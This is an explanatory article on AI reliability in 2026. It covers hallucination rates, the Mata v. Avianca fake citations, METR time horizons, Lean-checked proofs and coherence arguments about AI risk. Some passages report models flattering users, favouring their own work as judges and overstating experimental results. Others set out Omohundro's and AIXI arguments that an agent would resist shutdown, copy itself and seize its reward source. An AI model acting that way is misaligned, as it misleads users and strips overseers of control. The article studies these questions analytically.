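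More importantly, Xu and colleagues' definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the correct answer is something else. They proved that a model cannot answer every possible question correctly, but not that it must answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate in the ordinary sense. It answers a fixed list of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would have little use, but it shows that the impossibility depends on requiring an answer every time.

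The theorem also does not imply that errors are common, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. Users are unlikely to ask about a function built to contradict a particular model, and a model could be wrong on infinitely many questions that nobody asks.

Kalai and colleagues therefore claim that errors are inevitable only for base models that are well calibrated in the sense of δ. The usual training rewards such calibration. Further training can make errors avoidable by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know.

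### What a hallucination rate measures

Published hallucination rates range from a few per cent to more than half, partly because researchers divide the number of false answers by different totals. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines to answer the other 30. Its hallucination rate could be reported as 10 per cent of all the questions, 14 per cent of the questions it answered, or 25 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

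AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses the last definition. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks for the heat content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8 million British thermal units, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. Models take the test without web search, and the instructions tell them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model marks the results:

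hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, which is the penalty Kalai's formula gives for a confidence target of 50 per cent.

The table shows how three models did in November 2025. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from each model's published accuracy and either its hallucination rate or its net score. The hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.1 is also calculated, from its accuracy and net score.

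| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |

GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, but it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Haiku got far fewer right, but its hallucination rate was much lower because it usually declined to answer. On these figures, Haiku is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 83 per cent as much harm as a right answer does good.

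At the time, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program would have scored by declining every question. Opus led with 4.8.

Models have since become far better at this test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 12 per cent wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57 per cent, which is higher than the rate for Opus a year earlier, even though Fable gives far fewer wrong answers. The rate is high because Fable fails to get only a few questions right, and it answers more than half of those wrongly when it could have declined.

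Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. Voss (2026) notes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that this is the lowest among models that get at least 45 per cent of the questions right. If Gemini does get that many right, it answers at most about 2.3 per cent of all the questions wrongly. Google's model is the better choice for someone who would rather have no answer than a false one, and Fable is better for someone who can check the answers. Gemini's result is good evidence that a capable model can learn to withhold answers when it is unsure. LFM3-1.7B is third, with a rate of 8 per cent. Judging by its name, it has only 1.7 billion weights and can hardly know much, so a low rate alone does not show that a model is useful.

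The rate would also be different in a long conversation. *HalluHard* (2026) starts from 950 questions about law, medicine, research and coding and continues each as a conversation, so that an early mistake can lead to later ones. It counts a claim as a hallucination if its reference cannot be verified or does not support what the model wrote, so a true statement with an invented source counts. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 30 per cent of cases with web search and about 60 per cent without it. Stronger models have come out since. Search helped considerably, but a model can still misreport the real documents it finds.

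### Which weaknesses have faded

Results like these go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford tried to measure how quickly. They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend and estimated how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

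By that measure, 22 of the findings, or 44 per cent, had expired. Another 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had strengthened. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports that effects lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic six weeks after researchers described the problem, while a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

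Inventing references is one of the weaknesses that some later models have mostly overcome. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55 per cent of the works it cited did not exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, those models rarely invented references, though some others still did. Hallucinations about specialised subjects had lessened but not disappeared. Kalai's theory would predict roughly this, since specialised facts appear less often in the training data.

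The title of the Russian article, which means that models no longer invent references but flatter more and more, overstates the rise in flattery. One finding about flattery grew stronger, that models praise work more when they know the user likes it. But six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception expired, including the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. The other two findings that grew stronger were that models favour their own work when they act as judges and that they are bad at picking random numbers.

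The study is good evidence that a famous weakness from 2023 or 2024 may no longer exist, but weaker evidence about weaknesses in general. Developers are most likely to hear about and correct widely cited failures, so less conspicuous ones may last longer.

### Invented cases in court

Many people first heard of hallucinations through a New York lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. In early 2023 his lawyers filed a document citing several court decisions that neither the airline's lawyers nor the judge could find. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for the research. When he asked it whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

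Schwartz told the court he had wrongly believed that ChatGPT could not make up cases. This is one of the clearest recorded examples of the trust in computers that early critics of thinking machines feared. But his belief was narrower than faith in an infallible reasoner. He seems to have taken the chatbot for a kind of search engine, and an ordinary search engine may return irrelevant cases but does not make up new ones.

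Legal citations are easy for a language model to imitate because they have a rigid format, with two parties, a volume, a court and a year, and its training data contains many of them. Most individual cases appear in few documents, so the model can learn the format much better than it can learn which cases exist.

The practice continued after the fine. Voss reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases involving invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. By October, Hetzscholdt put the number of cases with sanctions at over 2,000, though the two figures may measure different things. A June report on Techdirt's *ai hallucinations* page describes lawyers for an American campaign group who were caught citing fake cases and whose corrected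 document contained more.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers, which produced a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. These were more common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose style suggested AI had helped write them. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

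Court cases over invented citations multiplied even as the best models were inventing fewer. One reason is that far more lawyers now use chatbots, many of them probably with older or cheaper models. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to check citations, and rulings come months after the filings that prompted them. A model that invents one citation in a thousand may also be more dangerous to a careless lawyer than one that invents half of them, because a few checks would probably not turn up a fake.

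Courts have mostly punished the people who relied on the machine. Voss describes an exception from May 2026, when a court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements rather than search results it merely displayed.

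## How reliable are the strongest AI systems in 2026?

People who ask whether an AI system is reliable may mean how hard a task it can do at all, how often it succeeds, or whether anyone can tell when it has failed. A system that proves a famous theorem on its hundredth attempt is extremely capable but rarely succeeds. If a proof checker rejects the other ninety-nine attempts, the failures waste money but mislead nobody. Finding a relevant legal case is fairly easy, and a good chatbot usually manages it, but when it invents one, a careless lawyer files the citation without noticing.

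### How long a task a model can complete

METR expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. An AI system's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed.
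2. An AI agent attempts every task, normally six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The professionals start without any background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who already knows it.

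*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. It was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or outperformed the skilled people who had tried them.

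The trend is more certain than the figure of 27 hours. For most long tasks, METR has had to guess how much time people need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that, in the set of tasks adopted in January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that were supposed to take eight hours or more. The change of tasks alone raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because few of the tasks were hard enough to test the model.

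In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the guesses matter by recalculating METR's results with allowance for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if METR's times were wrong by as much as two professionals' times typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true value of the 27-hour horizon could then be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

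### From half the time to nearly always

An agent that fails half the time is of limited use to someone who can't check its work. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate what an agent can do more dependably. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Ord, 2025) assumes that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. Errors then compound as they do over a long chain of steps. If T is the 50 per cent time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

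S = 2^(−t/T)

An agent would therefore complete a task twice as long as its horizon a quarter of the time. The longest task that it can complete with probability S is

t = T × log₂(1/S)

If T is 27 hours, this gives 8.7 hours for a success rate of 80 per cent, 4.1 hours for 90 per cent, about 23 minutes for 99 per cent, and a little over two minutes for 99.9 per cent.

In Ord's model, reliability follows capability after a fixed delay. The 99 per cent horizon would have to double about 6.1 times to grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, agents would complete 27-hour tasks 99 per cent of the time about 22 months after they first completed half of them.

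METR's results suggest that Ord's model is too optimistic about short tasks. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, where Ord's formula predicts 44 minutes. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 per cent horizon of 92 minutes, from which the formula predicts 30 minutes at 80 per cent, but METR measured 20. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held in November 2026, the best models would have an 80 per cent horizon of about 5 hours instead of 8.7. METR says that the trends at the two levels have been very similar, so the ratio has probably not changed much.

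The table compares Ord's formula with a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two published points.

| Human time for the task | Success rate by Ord's formula | Success rate by METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 24 hours | 0.07% | 13% |

METR's curve is also a simplification, especially at 24 hours, where METR had few tasks. But the direction of the difference makes sense, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an AI. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore fail at short tasks that don't suit it and succeed at long ones that do. It may also notice and repair a mistake, which Ord's formula does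 not allow for.

Someone who knew which tasks suited GPT-5 could therefore rely on it more than its average suggests. But succeeding in all six attempts at a task does not show that an agent is fully reliable on it, since an agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would do so about a quarter of the time.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another misfit. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, though difficulty rose steadily at other lengths. Ord's formula predicts that an agent with a one-hour horizon will complete 98 per cent of the two-minute tasks and 71 per cent of the half-hour ones, but Fithian's result implies that the two rates should be nearly equal.

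Measurement error might explain part of the gap between Ord's formula and METR's figures. In March, METR (2026) estimated that, because of uncertainty about human times, its 80 per cent horizons were too short and should rise by perhaps 20 per cent, while the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest models were too long and should fall by perhaps 30 per cent. If the same corrections applied to GPT-5, its 50 per cent horizon would be 96 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon would be 30 minutes, close to the 31 minutes Ord's formula would predict. But METR made the estimate for later models and was very unsure of it, so the match may be a coincidence.

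Nobody has tested the 23-minute figure. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would distort the result. If 1 per cent of the tasks were impossible to complete as written, even a perfect agent would succeed only 99 per cent of the time.

### Success at real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can mark them. Most jobs have less clear instructions and are harder to mark automatically. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when a program marked it.

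On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well agents perform inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (2026), the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks that involved inference, the process of running a trained model.

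In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He converted scores on other benchmarks to METR's scale and estimated that the best AI of early September should have had an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

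His benchmark figure is probably too high. In November METR found a time horizon of 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, not 80 per cent, and even Ord's optimistic formula converts that to only 8.7 hours at 80 per cent. With that lower figure, the gap would still be more than fortyfold.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly lower a horizon defined by an 80 per cent success rate. If a fifth of the tasks people gave an agent were impossible, whatever their length, the agent could never do better than 80 per cent, and its horizon at that level would be close to zero however capable it was.

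OpenAI's other figure also suggests that something besides task length causes many of the failures. By Ord's formula, an agent that completes 46 per cent of three-hour tasks should complete 80 per cent of 52-minute tasks, but Naam estimates that agents reach 80 per cent only on 12-minute tasks. If the two figures describe similar work, the agents fail at short tasks more often than their record on long ones would predict, perhaps because a request was unclear or they lacked information that a colleague would have had. Neither problem is a mistake in reasoning, but both make the agents less reliable.

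### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

In *Humanity's First Exam*, published on 24 November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind looked for failures on questions that need no expertise. They tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in groups of four similar ones. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

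The researchers put the questions to each model repeatedly and compared two scores. The generous score counts a question as correct if the model gets it right at least once. The strict score requires the model to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and across each group of similar questions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single attempt and had perfect generous scores, but their strict scores ranged from 80.5 to 92.4 per cent. Another model had a generous score above 98 per cent but a strict score of only 18.6 per cent.

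OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4 per cent, Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. This means the model failed about one group of questions in thirteen, not one easy question in thirteen, as Rojas took it to mean. A single wrong answer may be enough to fail a group. Under such a rule, a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has a 92 per cent chance of passing a group of four questions and a 72 per cent chance of passing a group of sixteen.

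The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it leaves out the many easy questions that every model always gets right. People might not get full marks either, since the researchers say that "a majority of humans can complete" the tasks.

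Pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which suggests that the models often start by misreading the picture, a mistake that valid reasoning can't correct.

A test can detect errors only if its own answers are right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. The review found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible, so a model that answered all 99 correctly would score about 84 per cent. As models overtake the people who write the questions, disagreement with the official answer becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong.

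### Proofs that a program can check

The best evidence for the reliability of AI comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science, where systems solved several famous problems in 2026. People confirmed the results in different ways:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.
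- By July Anthropic's Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when a set of formulas can be reversed. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that it was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.
- In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues mention a version of the more general hypothesis in Lean, the proof checker.

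On 24 November OpenAI also released a Lean-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts, 2026) describes the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI solved the other on the same day. The conjecture is about polyhedra, shapes with flat sides and straight edges, in any number of dimensions. An ordinary cube has six sides, and an ant can walk from any corner to any other along at most three edges. A 100-dimensional cube has 200 sides and about 10³⁰ corners, but the ant still needs at most 100 edges.

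The conjecture held that such walks are always fairly short. More exactly, it said that there is some polynomial p, a formula such as n² or 5n³, for which the following is true:

In every polyhedron with n sides, a path of at most p(n) edges joins any two corners.

This matters because the simplex method, a standard way to plan delivery routes and factory output, moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron. To disprove the conjecture, OpenAI's system had to show that for every polynomial, some polyhedron has two corners further apart than that polynomial allows. On those polyhedra, the simplex method can take a very large number of steps even if it always chooses the shortest path.

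When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that the statement at the top of the file follows from the axioms, regardless of how long the proof is or how many earlier attempts failed. People still have to read that statement and the definitions it depends on to confirm that it matches what mathematicians mean by the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

They need to look for mistakes in both the definitions and the statement being proved. For example, if a faulty definition of "edge" missed one side of a square, the two corners at the ends of that side would be three steps apart instead of one. A definition that missed many edges would make paths look much longer than they are, and Lean would accept a correct proof of a worthless result. The statement might also mention one particular formula instead of every polynomial. If that formula were the number of sides minus the number of dimensions, as in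 the original Hirsch conjecture, Lean would accept Francisco Santos's 2010 disproof of that conjecture under the new name.

Readers can guard against such mistakes by using Lean to check facts they already know, such as that opposite corners of a cube are three edges apart. This check would probably fail if "edge" were badly defined. Readers can also have Lean list every axiom the proof uses, to see whether somebody has assumed a difficult step instead of proving it. Specialists are the most likely to notice a wrong definition, and in this case they accepted the result. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who had worked on the problem for decades, titled his post *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026).

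This is much less work than checking the proof and more feasible than writing a specification for an AI that acts in the physical world. Mathematicians decide what a polyhedron is, so the definition doesn't have to match anything outside mathematics.

A good checker can make the output of a poor reasoner trustworthy. Suppose that only one in 100 of an AI's attempted proofs is correct, and that a checker accepts every correct proof but also accepts one flawed proof in a billion. The share of accepted proofs that are flawed is then

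(0.99 × 10⁻⁹) ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million. Now replace the checker with a tired referee who misses the flaw in one flawed proof out of ten. About 91 per cent of the accepted proofs would be flawed, although the AI is exactly as good as before.

The AI can also keep trying. With a success rate of 1 per cent, it has about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one correct proof in 300 independent attempts, and the checker will identify it. Von Neumann's majority vote would not work here, because a single correct proof would be outvoted 299 to 1. Repeated attempts can fail if the checker has a bug, which the AI may eventually exploit, even by accident.

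Success rates on hard problems can be very low. On one set of 68 mathematical problems, GPT-6 Astra solved two in the main run, which cost about $20,000, and five in total across all attempts by anyone, which cost more than $220,000. A list of solved problems shows what AI can do at its best, but leaves out most of the attempts.

### Research without a checker

Automatic checking also helps developers train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a program rewards a model for successful attempts so that it produces more like them, which is much easier when software can check which attempts succeeded. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify.

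METR's November update included some of those tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR said models were improving at tasks like these, but it is hard to tell how quickly because people have to judge every result.

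For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects, giving them two questions that human researchers had investigated but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. R&D World, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reported that in six-day runs with $3,000 budgets, agents could review the literature, write code, run experiments and produce papers. But they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using the reviewers' comments.

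Two questions are too few to establish a success rate, but the experiment suggests that the agents went wrong in deciding what was worth testing. A program that can report that an experiment ran without errors still cannot report that it was pointless.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two AI models could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain over the usual method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the usual method scored 60 on a test and the human method scored 70, the models' methods would score 61.5 and 60.2. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker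 evidence of whether they could have invented it.

Both of the original models also overstated their results in their write-ups. The exaggeration was easy to catch because Epoch's researchers already knew how much a good method could achieve. A company that asked an AI to find a new method would not know this in advance, and would have to repeat the experiments to check the write-up.

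## Which arguments about AI risk still assume an ideal reasoner?

The AI systems of 2026 make mistakes even on easy questions, so a warning that applied only to flawless reasoners would not apply to them. Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk use a model of flawless decision-making, the *expected-utility maximiser*, an agent that always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value by its own goals. Whether the mistakes of real systems undermine one of these arguments depends on how it uses the model.

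Philosophers often treat the model as a standard. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends it as an account of what rationality requires, and such an account can be correct even if most people fall short of it. An ideal agent can also serve as a limiting case if real systems come close enough to it, just as physicists use a frictionless surface, which no real surface matches, to get nearly the right answer for ice. The claim that advanced AI *will* maximise expected utility is a prediction, which the behaviour of real systems could refute. Writers on AI risk have sometimes moved from the standard to the prediction without arguing separately for the prediction.

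### From consistent choices to dangerous machines

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. His example in a talk that year, published as Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, was a robot that only wants to play chess. It would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources, because all of these would help it to win more games. Yudkowsky developed the argument in later essays, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, set out its premises so that he could test them. Put together, the argument runs:

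1. An agent whose preferences break certain rules of consistency will, in some situations, accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not accept such trades.
3. So its preferences will follow the rules, and by a mathematical theorem it will act as if it were maximising expected utility.
4. An agent of this kind, with almost any goal, will try to stay in operation, gain resources and protect its goal from change.
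5. If its goal conflicts with what people want, it will therefore be dangerous.

The agent finds the expected utility of an action by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a delivery robot assigns a value of 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 6 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. A fast route that gives the parcel an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 20 per cent chance of being lost has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A slow route that always delivers late has an expected utility of 6, so the robot takes the fast one.

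An expected-utility maximiser can reach wrong conclusions about the world. The robot may still lose the parcel, and its probabilities may be wrong if its evidence was misleading. The maximiser is ideal in that it never chooses inconsistently. In the strict version it is also logically omniscient, because comparing its options perfectly requires knowing everything that follows from them.

The theorem in the third step comes from John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It has four rules:

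- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, but not when it is too large.

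An agent's preferences obey all four rules if and only if someone can assign numbers to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected number. As *AI prediction case study 5 Omohundro's AI drives* points out, this theorem gives no reason to think that an AI's preferences will obey the rules. The first two steps of the argument have to supply that reason.

### A money pump

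The usual support for the first step is a *money pump*, a series of trades that drains an agent with inconsistent preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a story about academic jobs in 1955. Job A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, job B an associate professorship at $5,500 and job C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate thinks that one step in rank is worth more than $500, and so prefers A to B and B to C. But $1,000 outweighs two steps in rank, so the candidate also prefers C to A. If the dean charges $20 for each change of contract, the pump works like this:

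1. The candidate holds A and pays $20 to exchange it for C.
2. The candidate pays $20 to exchange C for B.
3. The candidate pays $20 to exchange B for A.

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less. After 50 rounds, the candidate would have lost $3,000. No set of utilities fits these preferences, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A, which would make A worth more than itself.

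The money pump works only if the dean knows the candidate's preferences and the candidate keeps trading. A candidate who saw the third exchange coming could refuse the first, although philosophers have devised more complicated pumps for agents who look ahead. So the example is better support for the claim that circular preferences are irrational than for a prediction that anyone will lose money because of them.

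Omohundro expected AI to get rid of such preferences. He said in the talk that competition removes only the weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting, but a self-improving AI would examine itself for every possible weakness and want to remove them all "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". He described the perfectly rational agent as the limit of this process, so his argument allowed for real systems that fall short of the ideal, though he then assumed that all AIs would want to be rational.

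### AIXI, the extreme case

Marcus Hutter, whose theorem about the fastest way to solve problems Omohundro had used, also proposed the most extreme model of an ideal agent. AIXI, which he first described in 2000, receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it has observed so far, and gives a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ). It then follows the policy with the highest value, where

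value of a policy = sum, over all these programs, of 2^(−ℓ) × (total reward the policy would earn if that program ran the world)

AIXI gives more weight to simpler explanations. If a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit everything it has observed, the shorter one gets 1,024 times the weight.

AIXI never makes a mistake in working out the consequences of a hypothesis, but it can still be wrong about the world, especially early on, because it learns by induction.

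Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to work out what every program will eventually do, and Turing showed that no machine can do this. Hutter also described a version that tries only programs up to a fixed length and running time. With a length limit of 100 bits, it would have to try about 10³⁰ programs for each decision. Researchers have built much cruder approximations that learned to play noughts and crosses and a simplified form of Pac-Man.

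AIXI is useful as a limiting case because it separates intelligence from good behaviour. It would seize control of the source of its rewards if it could and expected more reward that way, no matter how well it understood that its makers wanted something else. A much weaker agent could notice the same opportunity, so this conclusion doesn't depend on perfect reasoning. But theorems that rely on AIXI considering every possible program may not hold for anything that runs on a real computer.

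### Every behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that the fourth step does not follow from the third. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the objection that any agent could have a utility function that ranks its exact history of behaviour above all others. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives one point for each twitch, but it does not seek resources and is not goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

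An agent that falls for a money pump can still count as a maximiser. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. Its choices are consistent if we say that it values a banana at one o'clock more than an apple at one o'clock, a carrot at two o'clock more than a banana at two o'clock, and an apple at three o'clock more than a carrot at three o'clock. If every possible behaviour can be described as maximising in this way, we can't predict what an AI will do from the fact that it is a maximiser.

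*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between having consistent preferences and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence arguments describe a pressure on AI systems toward goal-directed behavior, even if they don't prove where any system will end up. This is plausible for an AI that already cares about results in the world. An AI that wants to win chess games has a reason to become more consistent if its inconsistent choices make it lose, but the twitching robot has no such reason.

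The reply requires an assumption about what the AI values. Bales suggests justifying one either by studying how current training methods shape AI systems or by arguing that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. Companies do train AI agents to achieve results, such as a program that passes its tests, so the assumption is reasonable. But it is based on what we know about companies and their training methods, and could not be derived from a theorem about consistency.

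### Preferences with gaps

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objected to the first step. Writers on AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that any agent that does not maximise expected utility can end up worse off by its own standards. Thornley examined these theorems and found that none showed this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. Others concern an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences, or assume that its preferences are complete.

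Thornley thinks completeness is the rule an advanced AI could most easily break. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. Often the extra dollar would not settle the choice, and Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*.

Someone with such gaps can defend against a money pump by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Without this policy, a person who starts with the egg and a dollar could exchange them for the album, then exchange the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar even though neither exchange went against their preferences. With it, they would refuse the second exchange and keep the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar they gave up. Thornley showed that, for an agent that knows what trades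 are coming and whose strict preferences are transitive, this policy blocks every pump of this kind without ever requiring the agent to act against its preferences.

Some readers complained that Thornley was attacking a claim nobody had made. One commenter noted that an AI might break the rules only in some trivial case that never arises, and be just as powerful. Thornley answered that he was disputing the weaker claim that every agent that is not a maximiser would lose out in at least one possible situation.

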